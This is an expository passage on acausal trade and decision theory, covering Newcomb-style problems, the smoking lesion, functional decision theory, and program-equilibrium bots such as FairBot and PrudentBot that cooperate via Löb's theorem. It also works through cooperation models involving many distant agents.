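A related case troubles Schwarz more. You have strong evidence for a certain set of deterministic laws, and you must raise your hand to affirm them or lower it to deny them. You want to tell the truth, so you should obviously raise it, but CDT seems to tell you to lower it. Suppose the distant past and these laws together imply that you will lower your hand. Raising it would then contradict the laws, so you would be affirming a falsehood, while lowering it leaves some chance that you are denying one. If they instead imply that you will raise it, lowering it would certainly deny a falsehood, while raising it would only probably affirm a truth. Lowering is better in both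 cases. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do here. The philosopher Cian Dorr says that the past would have been different if you had acted differently, although your act would not have caused the difference. This gives the answers Ahmed wants, but Schwarz doubts that a good state of affairs counts in favor of an act that did not cause it.

### The smoking lesion

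Causalists also have a counterexample. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

In the extreme case, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. An agent following EDT then expects $990,000 from abstaining and $11,000 from smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. But it seems foolish to give up a harmless pleasure when doing so doesn't affect whether one gets the disease. Causalists conclude that taking one box is foolish for the same reason.

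The usual reply is the tickle defence. The lesion acts by making people want to smoke, and an agent can notice this desire (the "tickle") before deciding. This desire is evidence of the lesion. Once the agent has taken it into account, smoking provides no further evidence, so an agent following EDT can smoke. Ahmed adds that EDT uses the agent's own degrees of belief, given everything it knows, and not statistics about smokers in general. Carlsmith doubts that the defence always works, because an agent may not be able to observe everything that affects its decision.

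The tickle defence can also weaken the case for acausal trade. Suppose A notices, before choosing, that its own style of reasoning is generous. B has the same style, so B gives with probability 0.9 whatever A does, and d falls from 0.64 to zero. The case for trade therefore depends on how much evidence A's choice adds to what A already knows about itself. An exact copy is a promising partner because A may have no way to learn the result of a calculation except by finishing it. A stranger with only a similar temperament is much less promising. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes.

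### Logical dependence

FDT is meant to get both cases right by recommending smoking and taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the predictor accurately models how the agent decides, while the lesion does not evaluate the agent's decision at all. They support this by noting that an agent following CDT would bind itself to taking one box before the predictor looks, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would have no reason to bind itself not to smoke, because that would not improve its chance of survival.

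Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336. Neither affects the other, and they don't need a common origin, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and other writers call it logical dependence. A coincidental match doesn't count: if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the first with a green one would leave the second pink.

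MacDermott and colleagues contrast FDT with CDT by imagining two agents that run the same source code on different machines. CDT involves changing what the code compiles to on one machine, which leaves the other as it was, while FDT involves changing what the code compiles to on every machine, which changes both.

Critics find the second idea obscure. A function that outputs "give" does so by mathematical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "withhold" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, but they regard the problem as technical because people cope well enough in practice. Kocurek treats it as one of the main challenges to the theory in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory,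 and Artificial Agents*.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes what could go wrong with FDT's suppositions. When mathematicians assume something false in order to refute it, anything follows from the assumption, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies that the opaque box is both empty and full. An agent's degrees of belief might also violate the laws of probability. And it is unclear whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for this one were different.

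Schwarz also objects to FDT's recommendations. Suppose I know that having children would make me miserable, and I believe that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I would probably not exist, and I value existing even in misery. So under FDT I should have children. I choose as if my father's choice and mine were both still open, which a reader could easily mistake for backward causation, but FDT does not imply that my choice affects his.

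Kollin has a different objection, which would matter even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles. Real agents only approximate an ideal decision theory, using different shortcuts and different amounts of computing power. Two such agents run different functions, so supposing a different output for mine changes nothing about yours. Under FDT's usual formulation I should then defect, even if we are very similar, unless there is a good enough chance that we use exactly the same approximation. In the give-or-withhold game, with B certain to exist and no other link between us, that chance would have to exceed one third. Kollin thinks it is far too small, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.

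One possible answer, based on Soares's view of the twins, is that two agents need to share only the small part of their reasoning that handles the decision, and on a simple problem they might share it exactly. Kollin considers a similar idea and finds it fragile. Kollin instead proposes keeping the updateless part of these theories but replacing the impossible suppositions with conditional probabilities, as in EDT. My output is then evidence about the output of a similar function, and this evidence weakens gradually as the functions become less similar. This matters a lot for acausal trade because hardly any distant partner would be running exactly the same function.

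### Philosophers who accept backward causation

A few philosophers say that a choice can cause an earlier event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, philosophers rarely discussed the idea before Michael Dummett and Anthony Flew took it up in the mid-1950s, partly because many people thought it contradictory. David Hume had defined a cause as the earlier of two events, which rules out backward causation.

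*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) builds on an example of Dummett's. Someone finds that an envelope never contains a bill if they say "Click!" before opening it. After months of doing this, they can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!" so as not to have been sent a bill. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Staying silent saves twopence whatever is in the envelope, but those who pay to say "Click!" get no bills.

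Price and Liu argue that such cases leave causalists with a dilemma. Causalists might identify causes by an independent rule, such as that causes never come after their effects, but they would then have to explain why rational choices must always follow that rule. Or they might say that A causes B when doing A is a rational way to get B. But then we can't use CDT to decide whether taking one box is rational, because we would need to know that already to say whether it causes the prediction. Price prefers the second account, on which taking one box can count as a cause of the million being there. CDT and EDT then recommend the same choice. Edmonds, who had long favoured taking both boxes, says he changed his mind after conversations with Price, partly because quantum mechanics is at least compatible with backward causation.

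Acausal trade does not need backward causation. The probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 came from a style of reasoning that A and B already shared, and they stay the same whatever we call a cause. If Price is right, an agent following CDT could also take part, and "acausal" would be a poor name for the trade. Even in Dummett's example, the idea was that nobody had posted a bill in the first place, not that the word "Click!" turned a bill into a letter from a friend.

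## Checking what each agent must know about the other

The simulation mistake is to say that each agent must run the other's reasoning step by step to find out what it will do. In the give-or-withhold game, A should give when 3pd > 1, where p is the chance that B exists and d measures how strongly their choices are linked. So A needs an estimate of d good enough to tell whether 3pd exceeds 1. Simulating B is one way to get that estimate, but it often takes a lot of computation.

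People often predict things without simulating them. Anyone who knows that a calculator works can predict that it will display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they know nothing about its circuits.

### Nested simulations

In the usual story, A and B each have enough computing power to simulate the other. Each watches the other and gives if the other gives. Heinen (2022) describes a larger-scale version in *Universes Out of Sync*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal. In it, artificial intelligences that control whole universes simulate all the other universes at once, in real time, and can therefore negotiate with them.

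If the story is taken literally, neither agent ever reaches a decision. B's action depends on what it sees in its simulation of A, so A's simulation of B has to contain B's simulation of A, which has to contain another simulation of B, and so on without end. The same thing happens with a program that runs its opponent, cooperates if the opponent cooperates and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program keep calling each other, and neither ever makes a move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) rejects simple simulation because of this infinite regress.

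The regress arises only if both agents simulate. If B always gives, or decides by tossing a coin, A's simulation of B soon finishes. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) covers another exception, in which A publishes its copying program first and B chooses afterwards. B then knows that A will match its choice, so B does best by cooperating. Agents with no contact cannot take turns like this.

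### Similar reasoning

A link based on similarity requires the least knowledge of the other agent. When A and B shared a style of reasoning, the chance that B gave was 0.82 if A gave and 0.18 if A withheld. Neither agent modelled the other's deliberation. A only had to know that B shared its style. ECL relies on links of this kind, so it is wrong to describe ECL as civilisations simulating one another.

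A still needs grounds for thinking that B is similar. Suppose A is only 60% confident that B shares its style, and thinks that otherwise B's choice is unrelated to its own. The link, d, falls from 0.64 to about 0.38, which is just enough if B certainly exists. At 50% confidence, d is 0.32, and A should withhold.

### Rough predictions

Under reciprocity, each agent has to predict the other, but the prediction can be rough. If A is sure that B exists, and B gives exactly when it predicts that A will give, Lewis's test requires B to be right more than two thirds of the time. This threshold is lower if B's gift is worth more to A.

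B has to predict withholders accurately as well as givers. If 90% of agents give, a predictor that always expects giving will be right 90% of the time. But its prediction about A will be the same whether A gives or withholds, so d is zero.

B may not even need to know which agent it is facing if the choices of agents like A are correlated strongly enough. In Christiano's wormhole analysis, a weak predictor can tell only that an agent belongs to some class, such as people who overthink things, but has accurate beliefs about how often members of that class cooperate. Suppose A's class has 1,000 members, and B gives with a probability equal to the share of members it expects to give. If A's choice is no evidence about the other 999, A's giving raises that share by 0.001, so d is only 0.001. But if each of the others is 40 percentage points more likely to give when A gives, the share rises by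 about 0.4, so d is about 0.4, which is high enough for A to give.

An agent that cares about the rest of its class can have a reason to give even without this correlation. Suppose all 1,000 members want gardens and each faces a partner like B. If A's giving raises every member's chance of receiving a gift by 0.001, it produces one extra gift on average. If A values gardens wherever they are, that gift is worth three gardens to A, and A gave up only one.

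Christiano considers the assumption about the predictor's beliefs the shakiest part of the argument. If B's estimate moves only half as much as the true share, d falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and an A that cares only about its own exchange should withhold.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that distant agents could never have a specific model of each other. They can know only what follows from their picture of the wider universe, including how agents in it are likely to think about acausal trade. The commenter therefore considers the standard example, in which two agents model each other, seriously misleading. If this is right, it rules out most reciprocity between particular strangers, but not links based on similarity or on predictions about a class of agents.

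### Programs that read each other's code

A proof about the other agent gives much more certainty than a rough prediction, but it requires much more knowledge. Researchers have studied such proofs in games where each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

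Researchers in the 1980s found a program that allows cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If I submit this program, you do best by submitting it too. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies. Even an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect.

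Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that would cooperate with a wider range of opponents. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, both cooperate. It can seem that both should defect, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has a rule for going first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong when they first heard the question, as Critch had.

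### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. The notation □p means "there is a proof of p". The theorem states that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □p → p ("if there is a proof of p, then p is true"), it can also prove p.

This is surprising because □p → p looks like a harmless statement of trust in one's own proofs. But if p is "0 = 1", then □p → p means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, i.e. that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

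For the two FairBots, let a be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and b be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □a → b, and □b → a. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□a and □b) → (a and b). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(a and b) → (□a and □b). A proof that both cooperate provides a proof about each.
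4. □(a and b) → (a and b). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. a and b. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and each FairBot finds it and cooperates. The argument does not depend on how the programs are written, so they can be in different programming languages and even use different systems of logic, within limits.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, is FairBot with cooperation and defection swapped. By the same argument, two such programs both defect.

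In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a simpler variant that needs no such theorem to cooperate with its own copy. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of that sentence mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial.

### PrudentBot

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. In the give-or-withhold game, FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could have had 3 by withholding, because it checks only what its opponent will in fact do.

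PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The added DefectBot check is closer to a test of d, since it looks for evidence that the opponent's cooperation depends on how others behave.

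The second proof needs a slightly stronger system. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof, because it cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that, within the class of programs they study, a program must check how its opponent acts toward a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. So the check isn't arbitrary, although some readers think it is because they believe what matters is how the opponent would respond to their own defection.

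### Limits on proof length

Strictly speaking, the original FairBot is not a computer program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch replaces it with a program that examines only proofs shorter than k characters. Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If k is too small, they find no proof and defect. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

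This matters for the regress because any real agent has limited time and memory. Two agents can finish reasoning about each other without either making an unjustified assumption.

### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) uses a later result, James Payor's lemma, to give a shorter proof of cooperation within a group. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma states that if the system can prove □(□x → x) → x, it can prove x.

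The formula is easier to follow in the plain words of *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). The group is trustworthy if □x → x is true, meaning that if it can verify that it will cooperate, it really will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This holds for any statement x.
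2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. This follows from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. The group is trustworthy. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The group is verifiably trustworthy, because line 4 has just proved that it is trustworthy.
6. x. The group cooperates. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

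A similar proof that starts by establishing Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) instead counts the levels of "I imagine you imagining me" that each argument needs. It found two for a FairBot modelled on Payor's lemma and four for Löb's method, so neither requires an infinite regress. A follow-up in July 2026 concluded that the Payor-based program was just the original FairBot, so it behaves the same way, and the advantage is that its cooperation is easier to verify.

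### Stopping the regress with a small probability

Simulation can also work, with one change to the copying program. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation will probably start another, but each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the process is certain to stop eventually. The deepest level cooperates and each level above copies the one below it, so both programs cooperate.

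The average number of levels is 1/ε, counting the original program. If ε is 0.05, there are 20 levels on average, or 19 simulations inside the original. The chance of more than 100 levels is about 0.6%.

The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the programs play only once, and levels of simulation take the place of rounds.

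Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the give-or-withhold payoffs with 1 added to each. This program always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates, and cooperates with probability ε if the opponent defects. The link, d, is therefore 1 − ε, which exceeds one third as long as ε is below two thirds. Oesterheld gives the same limit on ε for a cooperative equilibrium.

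A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. If ε is 0.05, the program loses an average of 0.05 units to a partner that always withholds, and two copies of it need an average of 19 simulations. Raising ε to 0.5 reduces the average to one simulation but increases the average loss to half a unit.

With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program must simulate two others, so each simulation leads to 2 × (1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, and the tenth level alone has over 600 simulations on average. The process is certain to end only if ε is at least one half. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every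 outcome that programs can achieve by comparing source code, as CliqueBot does.

Even if one agent simulates the other, the other may rely on a proof. Oesterheld proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the simulating program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates an opponent's small chance of cooperating with DefectBot.

### Whether arguments are cheaper than simulations

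Critch rejects the nested-simulation story on grounds of cost, claiming that it is much more efficient for two civilisations to write out arguments about each other. An argument can refer to everything B is able to prove with a single symbol, □, while a simulation has to carry out B's reasoning. The cost of the proof for two FairBots is also fixed, whereas two simulating programs take longer the smaller ε is, as Filan points out. (Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could notice that every level just passes "cooperate" upwards, and skip the simulations. But that would be a small proof about the programs.)

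The claim is convincing for programs like these, which their designers made easy to reason about, but less convincing for other agents. A short proof may take a very long time to find, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and Barasz and colleagues admit that their programs are often very inefficient. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, although one can still run the network. If B is like that, simulating it could take less computation than proving anything about it.

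Critch's main proposal is to reason about norms that many civilisations would accept. This requires only general knowledge of what such civilisations are like, not a formal proof about one particular partner.

### Why simulation keeps coming up

The misreading has some basis, because many discussions of acausal trade use simulation, partly because a perfect simulation makes the link easy to see. If B simulates A exactly and gives only if the simulated A gives, d is 1, without any argument about how similar the two minds are.

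Simulation also matters more under CDT than under the other theories, because a CDT agent that might be the simulation can have a reason to give. Suppose A cares about what the original receives, B gives exactly when the simulated A gives, and giving inside the simulation uses up nothing that A values. If A is the simulation, giving causes the original to gain 3, and if A is the original, it loses 1 by giving. A should therefore give if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it is the simulation. A proof or a rough prediction contains no copy of A that could be making the choice, so neither provides a CDT agent with this reason. The claim that acausal trade requires simulation may therefore hold only for CDT agents.

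Reciprocity with a particular stranger takes far more predictive ability than people have, though Christiano thinks it might not require literal simulation. Replacing "they simulate each other" with "they simply predict each other" corrects the error but may suggest that the prediction is easy.

### Readable source code

The results about FairBot and its relatives all assume that each program can read the other's source code. Critch calls this "an extreme scenario for two humans", though trivial for computer systems. Humans have no source code that anyone can read, and two agents with no contact cannot send each other their code. A could guess what program B is running and prove things about that program, but the proof would apply to B only if the guess was right.

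Filan therefore treats the proofs as a model of agents whose beliefs about each other are good but may fall short of proof, and Oesterheld reads the work in the same way. The hope is that something like Löb's theorem still holds for such beliefs, but neither of them is sure that it does. The theorems show that mutual prediction need not be circular. This answers the charge that acausal trade must lead to an infinite regress, but it does not show that distant agents could predict each other.

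The assumption is more realistic for parties that can share their code. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. Governments are also partly transparent, because others can read their laws and constitutions. But parties like these can usually talk to each other, so their cooperation would not be acausal trade in the strict sense.

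### Whether anyone would run the simulations

In 2026, Tom Davidson's dialogue *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* led to an exchange about whether simulations would serve this purpose. Davidson argues that a trader would especially want to simulate our world, because our civilisation seems close to being able to lock in deals. A simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade.

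One critic replied that nobody can yet be very sure acausal trade exists, since every known decision theory has serious problems. Even if it does exist, the critic added, whoever is simulating us may follow a theory that does not recommend it, or we may have nothing they want. A defender of the dialogue answered that acausal trade would require only that some powerful agents follow a suitable theory, and that even causal decision theory allows trade based on simulations. The critic distrusted any survey of the plausible theories, because for the field's first half century nobody thought updatelessness was worth investigating.

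Others questioned the market for information, since people often produce information useful to others without selling it. And people who simulate worlds for entertainment might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result, which would make their simulations a poor guide to what real civilisations do.

The critic also argued that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each could simulate only a sample and would have to use statistics to decide what to give. A civilisation could then accept the benefits without giving anything, and if enough did so, trade might collapse. The defender suggested that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each will also be simulated about a million times. Each could then reward only those it sees being generous to the civilisations they simulate. It remained an open question whether civilisations could ever arrive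 at this arrangement.

The arrangement would bring back the regress in a worse form. To see how a simulated civilisation treats the million that it simulates, the simulator has to run those as well, which makes a trillion simulations at the second level. A small probability ε of stopping would not help. Because each civilisation that doesn't stop runs a million simulations, the process is certain to end only if ε is at least 0.999999, and a civilisation with an ε that high gives to almost everyone regardless of what they do. Using the sample as a survey of how civilisations of a certain kind behave would take less computation. But if A is not in B's sample, A's choice is linked to B's only to the extent that A's choice is evidence about the civilisations in the sample.

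## Checking where the other agent is and whether it exists

Acausal trade does not require a multiverse. The definition requires only that the agents' choices be linked and that the agents have no causal contact, and two people in sealed rooms on the same corridor can meet both conditions. A's test for giving is 3pd > 1, where p is the chance that B exists and d is the link between their choices. Distance can affect p and d, but it is not a separate term in the test.

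Some of the confusion comes from ECL's original name, "multiverse-wide superrationality". Oesterheld applies the word "multiverse" to any physical theory that implies a universe large enough to hold many agents, including a single universe that is infinite in space, and admits that this usage is uncommon. Someone who summarizes the argument as needing parallel universes has probably missed this definition.

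### From the next room to another quantum branch

The simplest case is a copy in the next room, but Armstrong points out that an agent can interact with that copy after both have chosen, which it can't do with a copy in the next universe. Suppose A and B will meet afterwards, and there is a 60% chance that B will discover a refusal to give and dig up two of A's gardens. A then loses an average of 1.2 gardens by withholding and 1 by giving, so even an agent following CDT gives. Cooperation between neighbours is therefore evidence of acausal reasoning only if they have nothing to hope for or fear from each other later. Armstrong calls trade "fully" acausal only when the agents will never interact. A reader replied that the underlying phenomenon is the same in both cases, which is true of d but not of the other reasons to cooperate.

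Psychologists have studied something close to the next-room case. Oesterheld cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) in which participants were sometimes told the other player's move in advance. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Someone who cared only about the effects of their move should defect at a rate between 84% and 97% when unsure. Evidential reasoning could explain the lower figure, because a player's choice stops being evidence about the other's once they know what the other did. But the usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life.

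Separation in time is enough for acausal trade only if B doesn't learn what A did. If B lives in a later century and finds a record of A's choice, the two have causal contact, and the record could also ruin the trade. B already knows whether A gave, so B's choice gives it no further evidence about A. Unless B is updateless, it will withhold either way, and A can foresee this. A clearer example is a cosmological model in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses. Civilisations in different cycles could never meet, even if the universe were always finite and fairly small.

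Agents can also be too far apart in ordinary space to make contact. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a traveller who left Earth today at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. If space is infinite, we should expect infinitely many civilisations. If it is finite, it is still many times larger than the part we can observe, but estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary so widely that there may be few partners or none.

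Other quantum branches come closest to what most people mean by a multiverse. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted the many-worlds interpretation. Suppose A gives the interpretation a 40% chance of being true and thinks B exists only if it is. Then p is 0.4 and d must exceed five sixths. A near-copy of A in a branch that split off recently could easily meet that condition, but it would want nearly the same things as A, so they would have little to exchange. Branches that split off long ago are more likely to contain agents with different goals, but those agents' choices are less likely to correlate with A's.

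Some people stretch the term "acausal trade" to cover ordinary trade, or cooperation between ancestors and descendants, and say it happens all the time. In most of these cases, at least one party can affect the other. Oesterheld thinks acausal reasons rarely matter on Earth because there are relatively few people, they usually know a lot about each other, and they can reward or punish each other in later dealings.

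### Rooms that may be empty

Armstrong's *Acausal trade* includes uncertainty about whether each agent exists in its model. There are N rooms, and the agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ. Each agent has its own utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome, and acts only in its own room. It can give up some of its utility to raise another agent's, but it may not know N or what the others want.

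A's calculation already uses p to account for the chance that B does not exist. Armstrong deliberately leaves out a stronger idea, in which agents honour deals they would have made before knowing who they would be. Under such a deal, A might owe something to agents who could have existed but don't. Including these deals could turn acausal trade into a rule that everyone should maximise one shared utility function. An account in which A owes something to an agent that could have existed but doesn't describes this stronger idea.

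Armstrong then asks how much trade is lost when the agents become less sure of each other. Suppose A can help B a little almost for free, but each further bit of help costs more. When A has already provided x units, the next small amount costs A x per unit, so providing x units costs x²/2 in total. B's position is the same. Armstrong assumes that the two split the gains equally and that their choices match perfectly, so A can expect B, if it exists, to provide as much as A does. If q is the probability that the other agent exists, A's expected gain from providing x is

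qx − x²/2

The gain is largest when x = q, where it equals q²/2. If both agents certainly exist (q = 1), each provides 1 unit and gains 0.5. If the chance that the partner exists is halved to q = 0.5, each provides 0.5 units and gains 0.125, a quarter as much.

Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". A partner that is less likely to exist is less likely to help, and a partner that does exist also helps less, because it has the same doubts about A. A weaker link has the same effect as a lower chance of existence, since pd replaces q. With p and d both at 0.5, the gain falls to about 0.03, a sixteenth of its full value.

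Unlike in the give-or-withhold game, trade never stops completely here, because A can always offer a smaller gift. So whether doubt about B's existence ends the trade or only shrinks it depends on whether the first bit of help requires little sacrifice from A.

More partners can make up for some of this. If each act helps only one partner, an agent with n certain partners gains n/2. The gain grows faster with n if one act can help several partners at once. Armstrong concluded that there might be enough possible agents for a lot of trade to happen anyway, and that the number probably has to be large because so much guesswork is involved.

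### Why the number of agents matters

People discuss acausal trade in terms of a multiverse mainly because links between strangers are probably weak. With a single partner and a d of 0.001, giving is a mistake unless the gift is worth over a thousand times what the giver gives up. The same weak links can be enough to justify giving when there are a million partners.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* shows this with a model of 1,000,000 agents. I am one of 10,000 who share my values, and the values of the other 990,000 are neutral to me. An agent that defects produces $1 worth of what it values. An agent that cooperates produces $3 worth of value, split evenly among all the agents' values, so 3 cents goes to the values of the 10,000 who share mine. My choice raises the probability that each of the others who share my values makes the same choice by 0.002, and the probability that each of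 the rest does by 0.001.

The table shows how much my values gain from each choice.

| Source | If I defect | If I cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| My own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The 9,999 others who share my values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 who do not | $0.00 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **$21.00** | **$30.33** |

I should cooperate, and almost all of the benefit comes from agents who don't share my values. My cooperation is evidence that about 990 more of them cooperate, and each sends me 3 cents. That adds up to about $30, so my own dollar hardly matters.

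The main drawback of cooperating is that people who share my values also stop working purely for those values. So the result depends on how my link with them compares with my link with everyone else. If my link with everyone else drops from 0.001 to 0.0005, cooperating brings only $15.48, so I should defect. If both links double instead, defecting brings about $41 and cooperating about $61, which is nearly the same ratio as before.

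The break-even point is easy to find when the population is large enough to ignore my own act. Let f be the share of agents with my values, a my link with them and b my link with the rest. Cooperating is better when

b/a > (1 − 3f) / (3 × (1 − f))

With f at 1%, b/a must exceed about 0.33 for cooperation to be worthwhile, and in the model it is 0.5. Finnveden's estimate of how much ECL should change our priorities depended largely on the same ratio. If f is above one third, cooperation is worthwhile under the formula even when b is zero, because more than $1 of each $3 goes to my own values. I then have reason to cooperate without any acausal reasoning.

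Even the weakest links are good enough if the population is very large, but not otherwise, although the formula does not contain their absolute strength. If both links in the table were a hundred times weaker, defecting would bring $1.20, mostly from my own act, while cooperating would bring about 33 cents. If the population were also a hundred times larger, with 100 million agents and the same mix of values, defecting would again bring $21 and cooperating $30. Proponents of ECL want a large world for this reason, and the agents in it could come from any source.

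Besides infinite space and quantum branches, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* mentions eternal inflation, a popular theory of the early universe in which ours is one bubble among many. Only one of these three possible sources of other agents has to be real, and we don't need to be sure that any of them is. Suppose I may be the only agent, in which case cooperating wastes my dollar. With the figures in the table, I should still cooperate if there is more than about a 10% chance that the other 999,999 exist. With a hundred times as many agents and the same links, a 0.1% chance is enough. Oesterheld makes a similar argument for acting as though the world is large, but notes that it fails for some moral values. For example, someone who wants to raise average welfare may have more influence in a small world, and so should act as though the world is small.

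If the world is so large that it contains infinitely many agents with my values, both columns of the table add up to infinity and neither choice looks better. Armstrong avoids this problem by assuming that N is finite. Oesterheld expects that a good theory of infinite value would preserve most conclusions from the finite case, but there is no agreed theory yet. He also discusses modal realism, the view that every possible world is real. On that view, everything happens somewhere whatever I do, so it is hard to say why any act is better than another.

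### Partners with conflicting demands

A large supply of partners also leads to the main objection. In the 2026 LessWrong introduction mentioned earlier, a hypothetical student learns of an ancient civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places, and reasons that its descendants might donate $50 to a good charity in return for an apple in the right spot. One commenter replied that such civilisations might make up one in 10¹⁰⁰ of those that exist, and that none of them would know about the student or the apple. The commenter added that perhaps half would hate having an apple there and would fund something terrible instead. Another commenter said that any proposed trading partner has any number of rivals who want something different.

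This resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics answer that other possible gods might reward different behaviour, or punish belief in the wrong one. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers call this a formal problem for the wager rather than a substantive one, and argue that the objection fails even against Pascal's original argument.

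The demands do not have to cancel exactly for the objection to succeed. In acausal trade, we can weigh each demand by its probability more easily than in Pascal's case, because the rewards can be finite. (With infinite rewards, a likely god and an unlikely one offer the same infinite expected value.) But the expected gain from meeting a demand must still exceed what we lose by meeting it. Suppose I lose 1 unit of value by placing an apple, and I am certain that some civilisation will respond by either giving me 3 units or taking away 3. I should place the apple only if the chance of a good response is above two thirds. At 60%, I expect to gain 0.6 from the response, which is less than the 1 I lose. Nobody has evidence that distant civilisations are even slightly more likely to reward placing an apple than to punish it.

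A better response is to serve values that many agents are likely to share, which Critch recommends in place of one-to-one deals with particular strangers. Oesterheld observes that agents with different values often disagree about which futures to create but agree about many to avoid, such as those full of suffering, war and early death. One can also leave the question to later, better-informed agents, for instance by making future AI systems inclined to cooperate and able to work out what others want.

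This reply only reduces the problem, because the agreement Oesterheld describes is mostly among humans. One reader of Critch's essay imagined that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we have never thought of, and that we would offend them without knowing it. Another suspected that most agents in Critch's acausal economy are AI systems that their makers failed to control, and thought this made the economy even harder to reason about.

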